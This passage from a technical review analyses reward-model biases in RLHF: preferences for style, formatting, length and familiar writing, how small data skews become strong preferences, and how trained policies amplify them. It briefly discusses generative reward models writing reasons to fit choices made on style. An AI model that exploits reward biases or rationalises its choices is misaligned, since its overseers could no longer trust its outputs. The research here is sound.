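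Of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal, where the answers' styles match, and 46.6% on Hard. The Normal score shows that the model can often identify the correct answer. Its Hard score is close to chance because the wrong answer's advantage in style roughly cancels the right answer's advantage in correctness.

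A simple model can separate the two advantages. Suppose that correctness gives an answer a lead of $c$ and that a more elaborate style gives it a lead of $s$. With the logistic function $\sigma$, the three accuracies are

$$E = \sigma(c + s), \qquad N = \sigma(c), \qquad H = \sigma(c - s)$$

and solving the first and last for the two leads gives

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{E}{1-E} + \log\frac{H}{1-H}\right), \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{E}{1-E} - \log\frac{H}{1-H}\right)$$

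The estimates are rough because each accuracy is an average over four very different subjects. But the model predicts the Normal score, which the estimates don't use, to within about three points for every reward model in the next table. The scores for the Tülu and AllenAI models come from *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and the scores for INF-ORM and the Skywork-V2 models come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns are the estimates of $c$ and $s$.

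| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Lead for correctness | Lead for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 2024 | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2024 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2025 | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
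| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

Among the models with the best overall averages, Hard scores have risen from around 50% in 2024 to 86.5%, and to 93.5% in an experimental version trained on more data. Newer models are not always better, though. AllenAI's 2025 model scored below chance on Hard, and the smallest Skywork-V2 model did little better than chance despite having the same training data as the larger ones. Even the two Skywork-V2 models with about 8 billion parameters, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, differ by 16 points.

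Liu, Zeng and colleagues take the smaller gaps between settings as a sign that their data produced less biased models, but the estimates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Between Skywork's 2024 model and its 2025 successor on the same Llama base, the lead for style fell from 1.1 to 0.8, while the lead for correctness rose from 1.0 to 2.7. The change in correctness alone would have raised the Hard score to about 82%, and the change in style alone to about 54%. Annotators for the new dataset had to use a search engine for factual questions and have code run to see whether it worked, which would help a reward model learn what a correct answer looks like. Whatever caused the improvement, a policy trained on the newer model has much more to gain from being right than from adding headings.

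Liu, Yao and colleagues also found large differences between subjects. The 2024 Skywork model's Hard score was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, so it must have averaged about 64% in chat and safety. Style decided most of the comparisons in maths and code, where the errors were hardest to spot.

RM-Bench can't show how much of style's advantage comes from markdown and how much from length. In the safety questions, the correct answers average 25 tokens in the short version, 172 in the detailed one and 385 in the markdown one. GPT-4o had instructions to strip only the markdown, but markdown symbols are unlikely to account for the 213-token difference between the last two. Scores also vary between papers. Liu, Yao and colleagues report 50.7% on Hard for the reward model InternLM2-20B, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 62.8%. The rise to 86.5% is too large for such discrepancies to explain,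 but a ten-point difference between papers may not reflect a real difference between models.

### Reward models that explain themselves

Generative reward models write an analysis before they choose an answer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports overall RM-Bench scores between 66.2% and 75.7% for ten of these models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model scoring highest. The comparison leaves out Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B, which writes no analysis and had already scored 92.8% overall in July 2025. The paper doesn't report Easy and Hard scores separately, so its results can't show whether generative models are less influenced by style.

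A model's written analysis also may not be the real basis for its choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues note that a model rewarded only for choosing the right answer can decide on length or style and then write reasons to fit. In their experiment, such training raised the accuracy of the final choice from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of the verdicts on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. This is evidence of rationalisation, but the experiment didn't test whether the model's choices were based on style.

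### From rewarding length to penalising it

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length alone on five reward models, four from 2025 and one from 2023 based on DeBERTa, a small older kind of language model. They had Llama-3.1-8B try each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then asked the same model to rewrite each correct solution at two to three times its length without changing the answer. These verbose solutions averaged 477 words.

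Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and with the verbose correct one. If length had no influence, the correct solution would win equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
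| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish a right solution from a wrong one of similar length, so its 83.7% must come almost entirely from length. The four newer models recognised correct solutions much better but penalised the verbose ones. For AllenAI's model, the penalty nearly cancelled the advantage of being correct.

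A reward model can reasonably score padded answers lower, since the readers recruited by Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly disliked padding too. But it makes a mistake when it scores a short wrong solution above a rambling correct one, because the correct one is more useful to a student. The experiment may overstate how often this happens, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions, and any error it introduced while expanding them would be a good reason to prefer another answer.

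Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers' efforts to remove the preference for length from their training data. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model with and without those efforts. Also, not every 2024 model favored elaborate answers. On RM-Bench, the chat model SOLAR-10.7B, used as a reward model, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, which implies that it slightly favored plainer answers.

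AllenAI's model has the largest penalty for verbosity in the GSM8K test, but on RM-Bench it favours elaborate answers by a larger margin than any other 2025 model in the table. The two tests probably measure different kinds of length. GPT-4o made RM-Bench's short answers by summarising detailed ones, so the longer versions often contain steps or facts that the short ones lack. In the GSM8K test, the concise solution already includes the working, and the rewrite explains it again at greater length. The same reward model could therefore favour added detail and penalise repetition.

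Results on ordinary answers support this reading. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each question, with no instructions about length, and measured how reward correlated with length among the answers to the same question.

| Reward model | School maths problems | General chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.30 | +0.17 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | +0.02 | +0.13 |
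| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.03 | −0.06 |

The newer reward models have mostly lost the old preference for length. On maths, they have almost no preference within the normal range of lengths, and they penalise length only when a solution is nearly three times as long as it needs to be. On chat questions, three of the four still slightly prefer longer answers, which may contain more of what the user asked for.

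Newer reward models penalize hesitant wording no less than older ones. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The four newer models then preferred the correct answer over a confident wrong one 23 to 31 percentage points less often. The drop for DeBERTa was only 9 points, but its accuracy was often close to chance, so it had less room to fall. When both answers were wrong, Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B preferred the hesitant one at most 10% of the time, although a hesitant wrong answer is less likely to mislead.

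### A preference for familiar writing

Reward models may also respond to a writing style that no count of lists or words can capture. Fein and colleagues tested whether rewards rise when an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable the model found an answer and compared that with the other nine:

$$\Delta_m(x, y) = \ell_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, \ell_p(y \mid x), \qquad \ell_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{number of bytes in } y}$$

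Here $P_m(y \mid x)$ is the probability that language model $m$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Dividing by the answer's length in bytes keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. Subtracting the median removes the effect of text that is probable under all the models, such as common phrases. A high $\Delta_m$ means that the answer is more typical of model $m$'s writing than of the other models'. Fein and colleagues then correlated $\Delta_m$ with the reward for 4,800 answers from 24 language models.

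| Reward model | Resembles Qwen2.5-7B | Resembles Llama 3.1 8B | Resembles Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.01 |

Most of the correlations are weak. Their average size across the ten language models is about 0.1, or roughly 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. The largest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%. The newer reward models are no less sensitive to style than DeBERTa, but they favour different styles. DeBERTa gave higher scores to answers that resembled Llama 2, released the same year. The newer models favour answers that resemble Llama 3.1, and the three from Skywork give lower scores to those that resemble Llama 2.

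A reward model doesn't necessarily favour the language model it was built from. Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B gave slightly lower scores to answers that resembled Qwen3-0.6B's (−0.05). All five reward models favoured answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's, though none of them is based on it. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn these preferences from training data full of answers by Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

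Quality could also produce the correlations that they describe as contamination of the reward by style. Llama 3.1 is a better model than Llama 2, so answers that resemble Llama 3.1's writing may also tend to be better, and a reward model that judged only quality would then favour them. A paired edit could distinguish the two explanations only if someone could rewrite an answer in the style of Qwen2.5 without changing its quality.

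## Why does a slight skew in the data become a strong preference?

A reward model can learn a strong preference for lists from data in which lists win only somewhat more often than they lose. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested picked the more structured version in 89.5% of edited pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from their Skywork training data, lists beat non-list answers only 65.5% of the time. Part of this gap comes from how researchers measure the two figures, and part from how reward models learn.

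### Who labelled the Skywork pairs?

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the 65.5% to human annotators, but people labelled only about a sixth of the collection. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the source of the labels in the collection's first version, which had 81,973 pairs.

| Labeller | Pairs | Share | Which answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% | the highest-scoring of five answers by a Llama model, against the lowest-scoring |
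| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% | a sound answer, against a well-formed one with specific errors |
| People, for helpfulness | 7,221 | 9% | the answer with the higher helpfulness rating |
| People, for safety | 6,709 | 8% | a refusal if the request is harmful, compliance if it is harmless |

A rule determines the winner in each safety pair, so only 9% of the labels reflect people's views on which answer was more helpful. The four reward models were trained on a revised version of the collection, whose shares may differ somewhat.

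The 65.5% therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's choices. This makes it harder to explain, because ArmoRM strongly favoured bold text but not lists in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Lists may have won partly because they often contain bold labels. Maths problems also make up half of the ArmoRM pairs, and a solution in numbered steps may be correct more often. Either effect would make lists win more often without any preference for lists themselves.

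Comparing the best of five answers with the worst also widens the skew. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the best and worst of five is about twice the gap between two answers drawn at random, so the average difference in any feature that rises steadily with the score also roughly doubles. Liu and colleagues suspected ArmoRM of a bias because it often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They lowered the small model's scores by 0.1 to compensate, which changed which pairs entered the collection but not which answer won within a pair.

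### From 65.5% to 89.5%

A reward model could reproduce the training labels faithfully and still pick lists far more often in edited pairs, where the two answers differ in little besides the use of a list. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, so the one with a list often loses for some other reason.

Suppose one of two answers contains a list, which adds 0.4 points to its score, and all the other differences between the answers add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The answer with the list then wins 65.5% of the time. If editing shrinks the standard deviation of those other differences to 0.32, it wins 89% of the time. The preference for lists is equally strong in both cases, but the other differences are less likely to outweigh it in the second.

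The skew does not grow for every feature. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, but the reward models picked the more technical version in 47.5% of edited pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that models rely too heavily on structure, length, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On average across these five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human judgements of the edited pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because people slightly disfavoured these features while the model favoured them.

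However, the −0.12 figure comes from the study's own raters, who had not labelled the training data. The contrast shows that the model disagreed with those raters, but it can't show that training turned a weak correlation in the labels into a strong one. The average also obscures the result for structure, which the raters liked about as much as the models did.

### Adding a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training data by controlling what went into it. They built 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, each containing two answers to the same prompt with GPT-4 scores more than one point apart. To make a baseline, they deleted the pairs that contained the pattern they wanted to study, either bold text or lists.

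They then took other answers that did contain the pattern, made a copy of each without it, and paired each original with its copy, marking the original as the chosen answer. They added a small number of these pairs to the baseline and trained a reward model on the mixture for one pass, starting from Llama 3 8B, a chat model. They tested the reward model on their edited pairs.

| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
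|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

A share of 0.7% means at most about 500 pairs. Training used batches of 128, so each batch contained about one. For lists, the first 100 or so pairs produced most of the effect. For bold text, the largest increase came between roughly 250 and 500 pairs. The smaller changes in the table could be due to chance, since each win rate has a margin of error of up to seven points.

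The baseline model slightly preferred bold text even though its training pairs contained none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples doesn't fully remove the bias. The chat model they started from wrote a lot of bold text, and the reward model may have inherited the preference from it.

The effect is less surprising than "less than 1%" suggests. Zhang and colleagues had deleted every other pair with lists, so the added pairs were the only evidence about lists in the data. In ordinary data, where many answers contain lists and some of them lose, 500 extra pairs would probably matter much less. The test pairs were also made with the same editing procedure as the added pairs, so a reward model could have learned to penalise traces of the editing, such as an awkward sentence where a list used to be, as well as the missing list.

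### What one pair can teach

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, provide a theory that helps to explain these results. They describe each answer by a set of numerical features. Some of these measure its quality, and others, such as format, are spurious. An answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. For each preference pair, let $d$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and let $w$ be the change in the weights since training began. The DPO loss is then

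$$L(w) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma(\beta\, w^\top d)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. A reward model whose score is a weighted sum has the same loss with $\beta = 1$ and $w$ as its weights. Each pair pushes the weights by an amount proportional to

$$\beta\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta\, w^\top d)\bigr)\, d$$

Training on a pair therefore changes only the weights of features on which the two answers differ. Suppose one basil answer beats another because it is more accurate, but it is also longer and uses a list. The update is then spread over the weights for accuracy, length and format. If the two answers differ only in the list, the whole update goes to the weight for format, because changing that weight is the only way to fit the label.

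The formatted answer won in every pair that Zhang and colleagues added, so those pairs also all push in the same direction. In ordinary data, pairs in which the plainer answer wins push the other way. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to reduce a bias. If the formatted answer and the plainer one each win half the time, training shrinks the weight for format.

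### Where the weights settle

To find where training ends up, Moya and colleagues assume that the score differences stay small. Near zero, the loss for one pair is approximately a quadratic:

$$-\log \sigma(z) \approx \log 2 - \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8}$$

Substituting $z = \beta\, w^\top d$ and averaging over the pairs gives

$$L(w) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\, w^\top \mu + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\, w^\top \Sigma\, w, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[d], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^\top]$$

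The vector $\mu$ contains the chosen answers' average lead on each feature. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the average squares and products of the differences, known as second moments. The loss is lowest where its gradient is zero:

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\, w = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The approximation is good for $z$ between −1 and 1, where the predicted chance of winning is off by less than two percentage points. At $z = 2$, the error reaches 12 points.

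Applied to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the formula gives a surprising answer. Let a share $s$ of the pairs differ only in format, by one unit, with the formatted answer always winning. No other pair differs in format. The format entries of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are then both $s$, and the cross moment with quality is zero, so the format weight is

$$w_{\text{format}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{s}{s} = \frac{2}{\beta}$$

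The share cancels out, so adding ten times as many pairs only gets the model to the same final weight sooner. (Under the exact loss there is no final weight, and the weight keeps growing for as long as training continues, because no pair favours the plain answer.) This cancellation fits the results for lists, where ten times as many pairs raised the win rate only from 71.5% to 79.5%, but it fits the late jump for bold text less well.

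### Mean bias and leakage

In ordinary data, better answers often have more formatting as well. Suppose there are just two features, quality and format. Each has a second moment of 1, and their cross moment is 0.5. Chosen answers lead by 0.4 on quality and by 0.3 on format. The formula gives

$$w^\star = \frac{2}{\beta} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{0.75} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 - 0.15 \\ 0.3 - 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \approx \frac{2}{\beta} \begin{pmatrix} 0.333 \\ 0.133 \end{pmatrix}$$

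Format ends up with 40% as much weight as quality, although by assumption it contributes nothing to an answer's value.

Moya and colleagues divide the format weight into two parts. Mean bias comes from the chosen answers' average lead on format, and correlation leakage comes from the link between format and quality. Writing $\rho$ for the cross moment, the division for this example is

$$w_{\text{format}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\Bigl[\underbrace{\frac{\mu_{\text{format}}}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{mean bias: } 0.400} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{\rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}}}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{leakage: } 0.267}\Bigr]$$

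The leakage term has a minus sign, so when better answers tend to have more formatting, the correlation lowers the format weight. This happens because quality already explains part of the formatted answers' success. Without any correlation, the factor for format would have been 0.3 instead of 0.133. If the correlation stayed at 0.5 but chosen answers had no lead on format, the factor would be −0.267, and the model would penalise formatting. The word "leakage" suggests instead that format picks up some of the credit for quality, and Moya and colleagues do say in their later paper that spurious features inherit the predictive signal of quality.

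The two parts cancel exactly when the chosen answers' lead on format is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Labellers who ignored format would produce this lead, because they would choose better answers, and those answers would have more formatting only to the extent that better answers generally do. The format weight in the example comes entirely from the extra 0.1. Moya and colleagues treat such a cancellation as a rare exception, since it would almost never happen if the averages in $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ took arbitrary values.

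*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post presenting the same work to a wider audience, claims that models learn spurious weights even from unlimited data whose labels perfectly match true value. In the two-feature formula, the model learns no spurious weight on format if format rises in proportion to quality, apart from random variation. For the model to learn one, the labels must favour format beyond what quality explains, or the relationship between format and quality must be less regular.

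A format weight can still arise from careful labels if the model can't measure quality accurately. Suppose its measure of quality contains as much noise as signal, which doubles the second moment of that feature to 2. If the labels ignore format, the leads are 0.4 for quality and 0.2 for format, and the weights are proportional to 0.171 and 0.114. Format now helps predict which answer is better, so it receives some of the weight that would otherwise go to quality. Reward models from 2024 often failed to detect errors in maths and code, so this is probably a common cause of format bias. It would also explain why style has less effect on Skywork's later models, which detect errors much better.

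Stopping training early has a similar effect. Moya and colleagues show that the first training step changes the weights in proportion to $\mu$, before the correlations in $\Sigma$ matter. With careful labels and leads of 0.4 for quality and 0.2 for format, format at first gains half as much weight as quality, and only further training removes it. This takes longer when format and quality are more closely correlated. With a cross moment of 0.99, format loses its weight about 200 times more slowly than it gained it.

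One of their experiments used features with a correlation of 0.99. They trained a small Llama model with DPO to recommend one of two fictional hotels. Which hotel was better depended on features such as price, distance and star rating, but in the training data the better hotel also tended to have a bigger lobby, more employees and other irrelevant attributes. The model chose correctly in 92% of new cases of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant attributes were no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation.

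### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

The final weights depend only on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which are averages over the source of the data. Collecting more pairs from that source makes the estimates of these averages more precise but does not change the averages themselves. In the two-feature example, a small dataset might give format a factor of 0.05 or 0.25 by chance, while a very large one would give 0.133.

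Moya and colleagues make the same point about performance after training. They divide a model's shortfall on new data into an estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows, and an error due to the change in the data, which doesn't. They also trained a small neural network on artificial preference pairs and tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. The network was right only about 25% of the time, and increasing the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000 made no difference. Because the features were artificial and the reversal was extreme, the experiment shows that the problem can persist but doesn't measure how large it is in chat data.

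A format weight does little damage as long as format stays correlated with quality. In the worked example, the preferred answer leads by an average of 0.35 points. If preferred answers no longer have more formatting than the others, the lead drops to 0.27. If they have 0.3 units less formatting, it drops to 0.19. A chat model in training can cause such a change by adding lists to any answer, good or bad.

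Adding pairs in which a plain, correct answer beats a formatted, wrong one can help reduce the preference for formatting. These pairs narrow the average difference in formatting between chosen and rejected answers, and they weaken the correlation between formatting and quality.

### Why the labels can't show which features are spurious

Moya and colleagues start by assuming that some features determine quality and the others are spurious. This division cannot be inferred from $\mu$ or $\Sigma$. If the two features in the example had no names, the formula would give the same weights, and nobody could tell from the numbers which feature determined quality.

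There are at least three possible explanations for the extra lead on format. Headings may help readers find what they need, in which case format deserves some weight. Hurried labellers may take headings as a sign of care. Or writers who use headings may also make fewer mistakes of a kind the measured features don't capture. All three can produce exactly the same labels, an ambiguity that Lamparth and colleagues describe and that more comparisons don't resolve.

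Paired edits can test the third explanation, because both versions contain the same mistakes. They can't distinguish the first two, because a reader who benefits from the headings and one who is merely impressed by them will pick the same version. Distinguishing those requires testing how well people can use each version, for example by counting the steps that cooks miss in a recipe.

The skew in the Skywork pairs may also arise because some users asked for a list, and an answer that provides one should usually win. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o record whether each question called for a list, but the 65.5% covers both kinds of question. A separate figure for questions that didn't call for a list would be better evidence of format bias, though it would still mostly describe ArmoRM's choices.

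## Does format bias carry into the trained models?

Models trained on a reward that favours formatting use more formatting, at least in experiments on small open models. Commercial chatbots have distinctive formatting habits, but it is harder to show that preference training caused them, because developers also shape format through example answers and written instructions.

### From a 65.5% preference to a 98% list rate

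In the sample of Skywork pairs, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time. Suppose that the lists themselves earned this whole advantage. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a list then adds this many points to an answer's score:

$$w = \log\frac{0.655}{1 - 0.655} \approx 0.64$$

How much this changes a model's output depends on how the developer uses the score. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, however small its lead. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the developer will always keep one with a list when there is one. For a model that uses lists in 10% of its answers, at least one of 16 draws will have a list 81% of the time, so 81% of the kept answers will have lists. If quality varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of one point, that share falls to about 24%.

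Training has a different effect. The best policy under the drift penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the share of answers with lists, $p$, changes as follows:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1 - p_{\text{old}}}\; e^{w/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the last factor is about 600, so starting odds of 1 to 9 become about 67 to 1, and the list rate rises from 10% to more than 98%. Differences in quality reduce this effect in best-of-n but not here, as long as quality is unrelated to whether an answer uses a list. Quality then multiplies the probabilities of both groups of answers by the same average factor, which cancels in the odds.

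The table gives the predicted list rate for weaker preferences and other values of $\beta$, always starting from 10%.

| How often the list wins | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 11% | 20% | 99.7% |
| 55% | 12% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 14% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 65.5% | 17% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, matters as much as the preference. With $\beta$ at 1, a model that started with lists in half its answers would end up with lists in 65.5% of them, the same rate at which lists won in the data. Researchers often use much smaller values. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF). *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) also uses 0.1, following earlier studies. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses 5 for most of its models,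 but its version of DPO divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length in tokens. For a 200-token answer, that is roughly equivalent to 0.025 in the ordinary formula, which is a weaker penalty than 0.1.

Real training stops well short of the optimum because developers train for a limited number of steps and the model learns only from the answers in its training data. The calculation also assumes that a list is worth 0.64 points on every prompt, which is unlikely. Lists probably win 65.5% of the time partly because they appear in better answers. If a list by itself would win only 52% of the time, the predicted rate at $\beta = 0.1$ is 20%.

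### DPO and PPO on a biased reward

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with their reward models, including those with an injected preference for bold text or lists. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used both often. For each of about 59,000 prompts, it wrote five answers, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a DPO pair. This is offline DPO because all the answers came from the starting model.

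Each of the four reward models, the three injected ones and the baseline, produced a policy that used more bold text and more lists than Llama-3-8B-it. This is surprising for the baseline, which had shown almost no preference for lists in paired edits. It may have rewarded something else that tends to come with lists, such as longer or more thorough answers.

For their second experiment, they switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, which had learned from example answers but had no preference training and almost never used bold. They trained it with the reward model that had both injected preferences, using offline DPO, PPO and iterative DPO. For iterative DPO, they split 60,000 prompts into three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, the reward model ranked them, and the updated model became the reference for the next round's drift penalty.

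| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| Other team's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |
| Other team's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |

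Iterative DPO amplified both features more than offline DPO did, with the same number of prompts. The formula suggests one reason. Each round applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ to a model that has already changed, so the optimum after three rounds is

$$\pi_3(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{3r/\beta}$$

which is what a single round would aim for with a penalty one third as strong.

Fresh answers are probably the other reason, especially for bold text. If 0.37% of the starting model's answers have bold, fewer than 2% of prompts will have a bold answer in their set of five, so offline DPO has few chances to reward it. Zhang and colleagues found that one round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on all 60,000. If the model then used bold at offline DPO's rate of 4.2%, about 19% of the sets in the second round would include a bold answer, roughly ten times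 the share in the first. PPO also scores fresh answers throughout training, which is consistent with its high bold rate.

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of a list by about 3.4, far below the calculated optimum of 600. It multiplied the odds of bold by about 100. These averages probably understate the change on some prompts, because other prompts, such as requests for a one-word answer, will rarely get a list whatever the reward.

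The experiment doesn't show how much of the growth came from the injected preferences, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run iterative DPO or PPO with a reward model that lacked them. The models in the last two rows of the table are the closest thing to a control. Other teams trained them from the same starting point, with larger preference datasets and no deliberate injection. One of them used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model trained on the injected reward, so ordinary preference data can evidently produce heavy formatting by itself.

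The gains in quality are also hard to judge. Iterative DPO tripled the AlpacaEval win rate, but accuracy on MATH, a harder set of maths problems, rose only from 30.0% to 30.7%, and accuracy on the HumanEval coding test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. The model may have become better at ordinary conversation, which MATH and HumanEval don't measure. But some of the higher win rate could come from formatting, since AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge probably favors bold text and the length control doesn't correct for that.

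Best-of-n had a milder effect. Zhang and colleagues drew answers from Llama-3-8B-it and used the reward model with both injected preferences to select among them. As $n$ grew, the share of selected answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. If the score had depended only on lists and each draw had been independent, selecting from two answers would have raised a 57.1% list rate to 82%. Other differences in score must often have outweighed the list. Many prompts also probably get a list in every draw or in none, so selection can't change their list rate.

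### Length in early RLHF

Researchers noticed the same amplification in length before they studied bold text and lists. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers, Stack uses votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains dialogues written by a language model that was instructed to be more or less helpful.

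To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group can't come from a shift to longer answers. They also trained models on a reward that ignored content and was highest at a target length, falling as answers became shorter or longer. For further comparison, they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

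| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model: ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and only 2% was not due to length. The 2% is a shaky estimate, because few answers from the trained model were as short as those from the starting model. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the drift penalty, which kept the two models' answer lengths closer together, the share not due to length was still only 15%.

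The length-only reward produced nearly the same win rates as a reward model trained on preferences. Language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour length themselves. But that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers.

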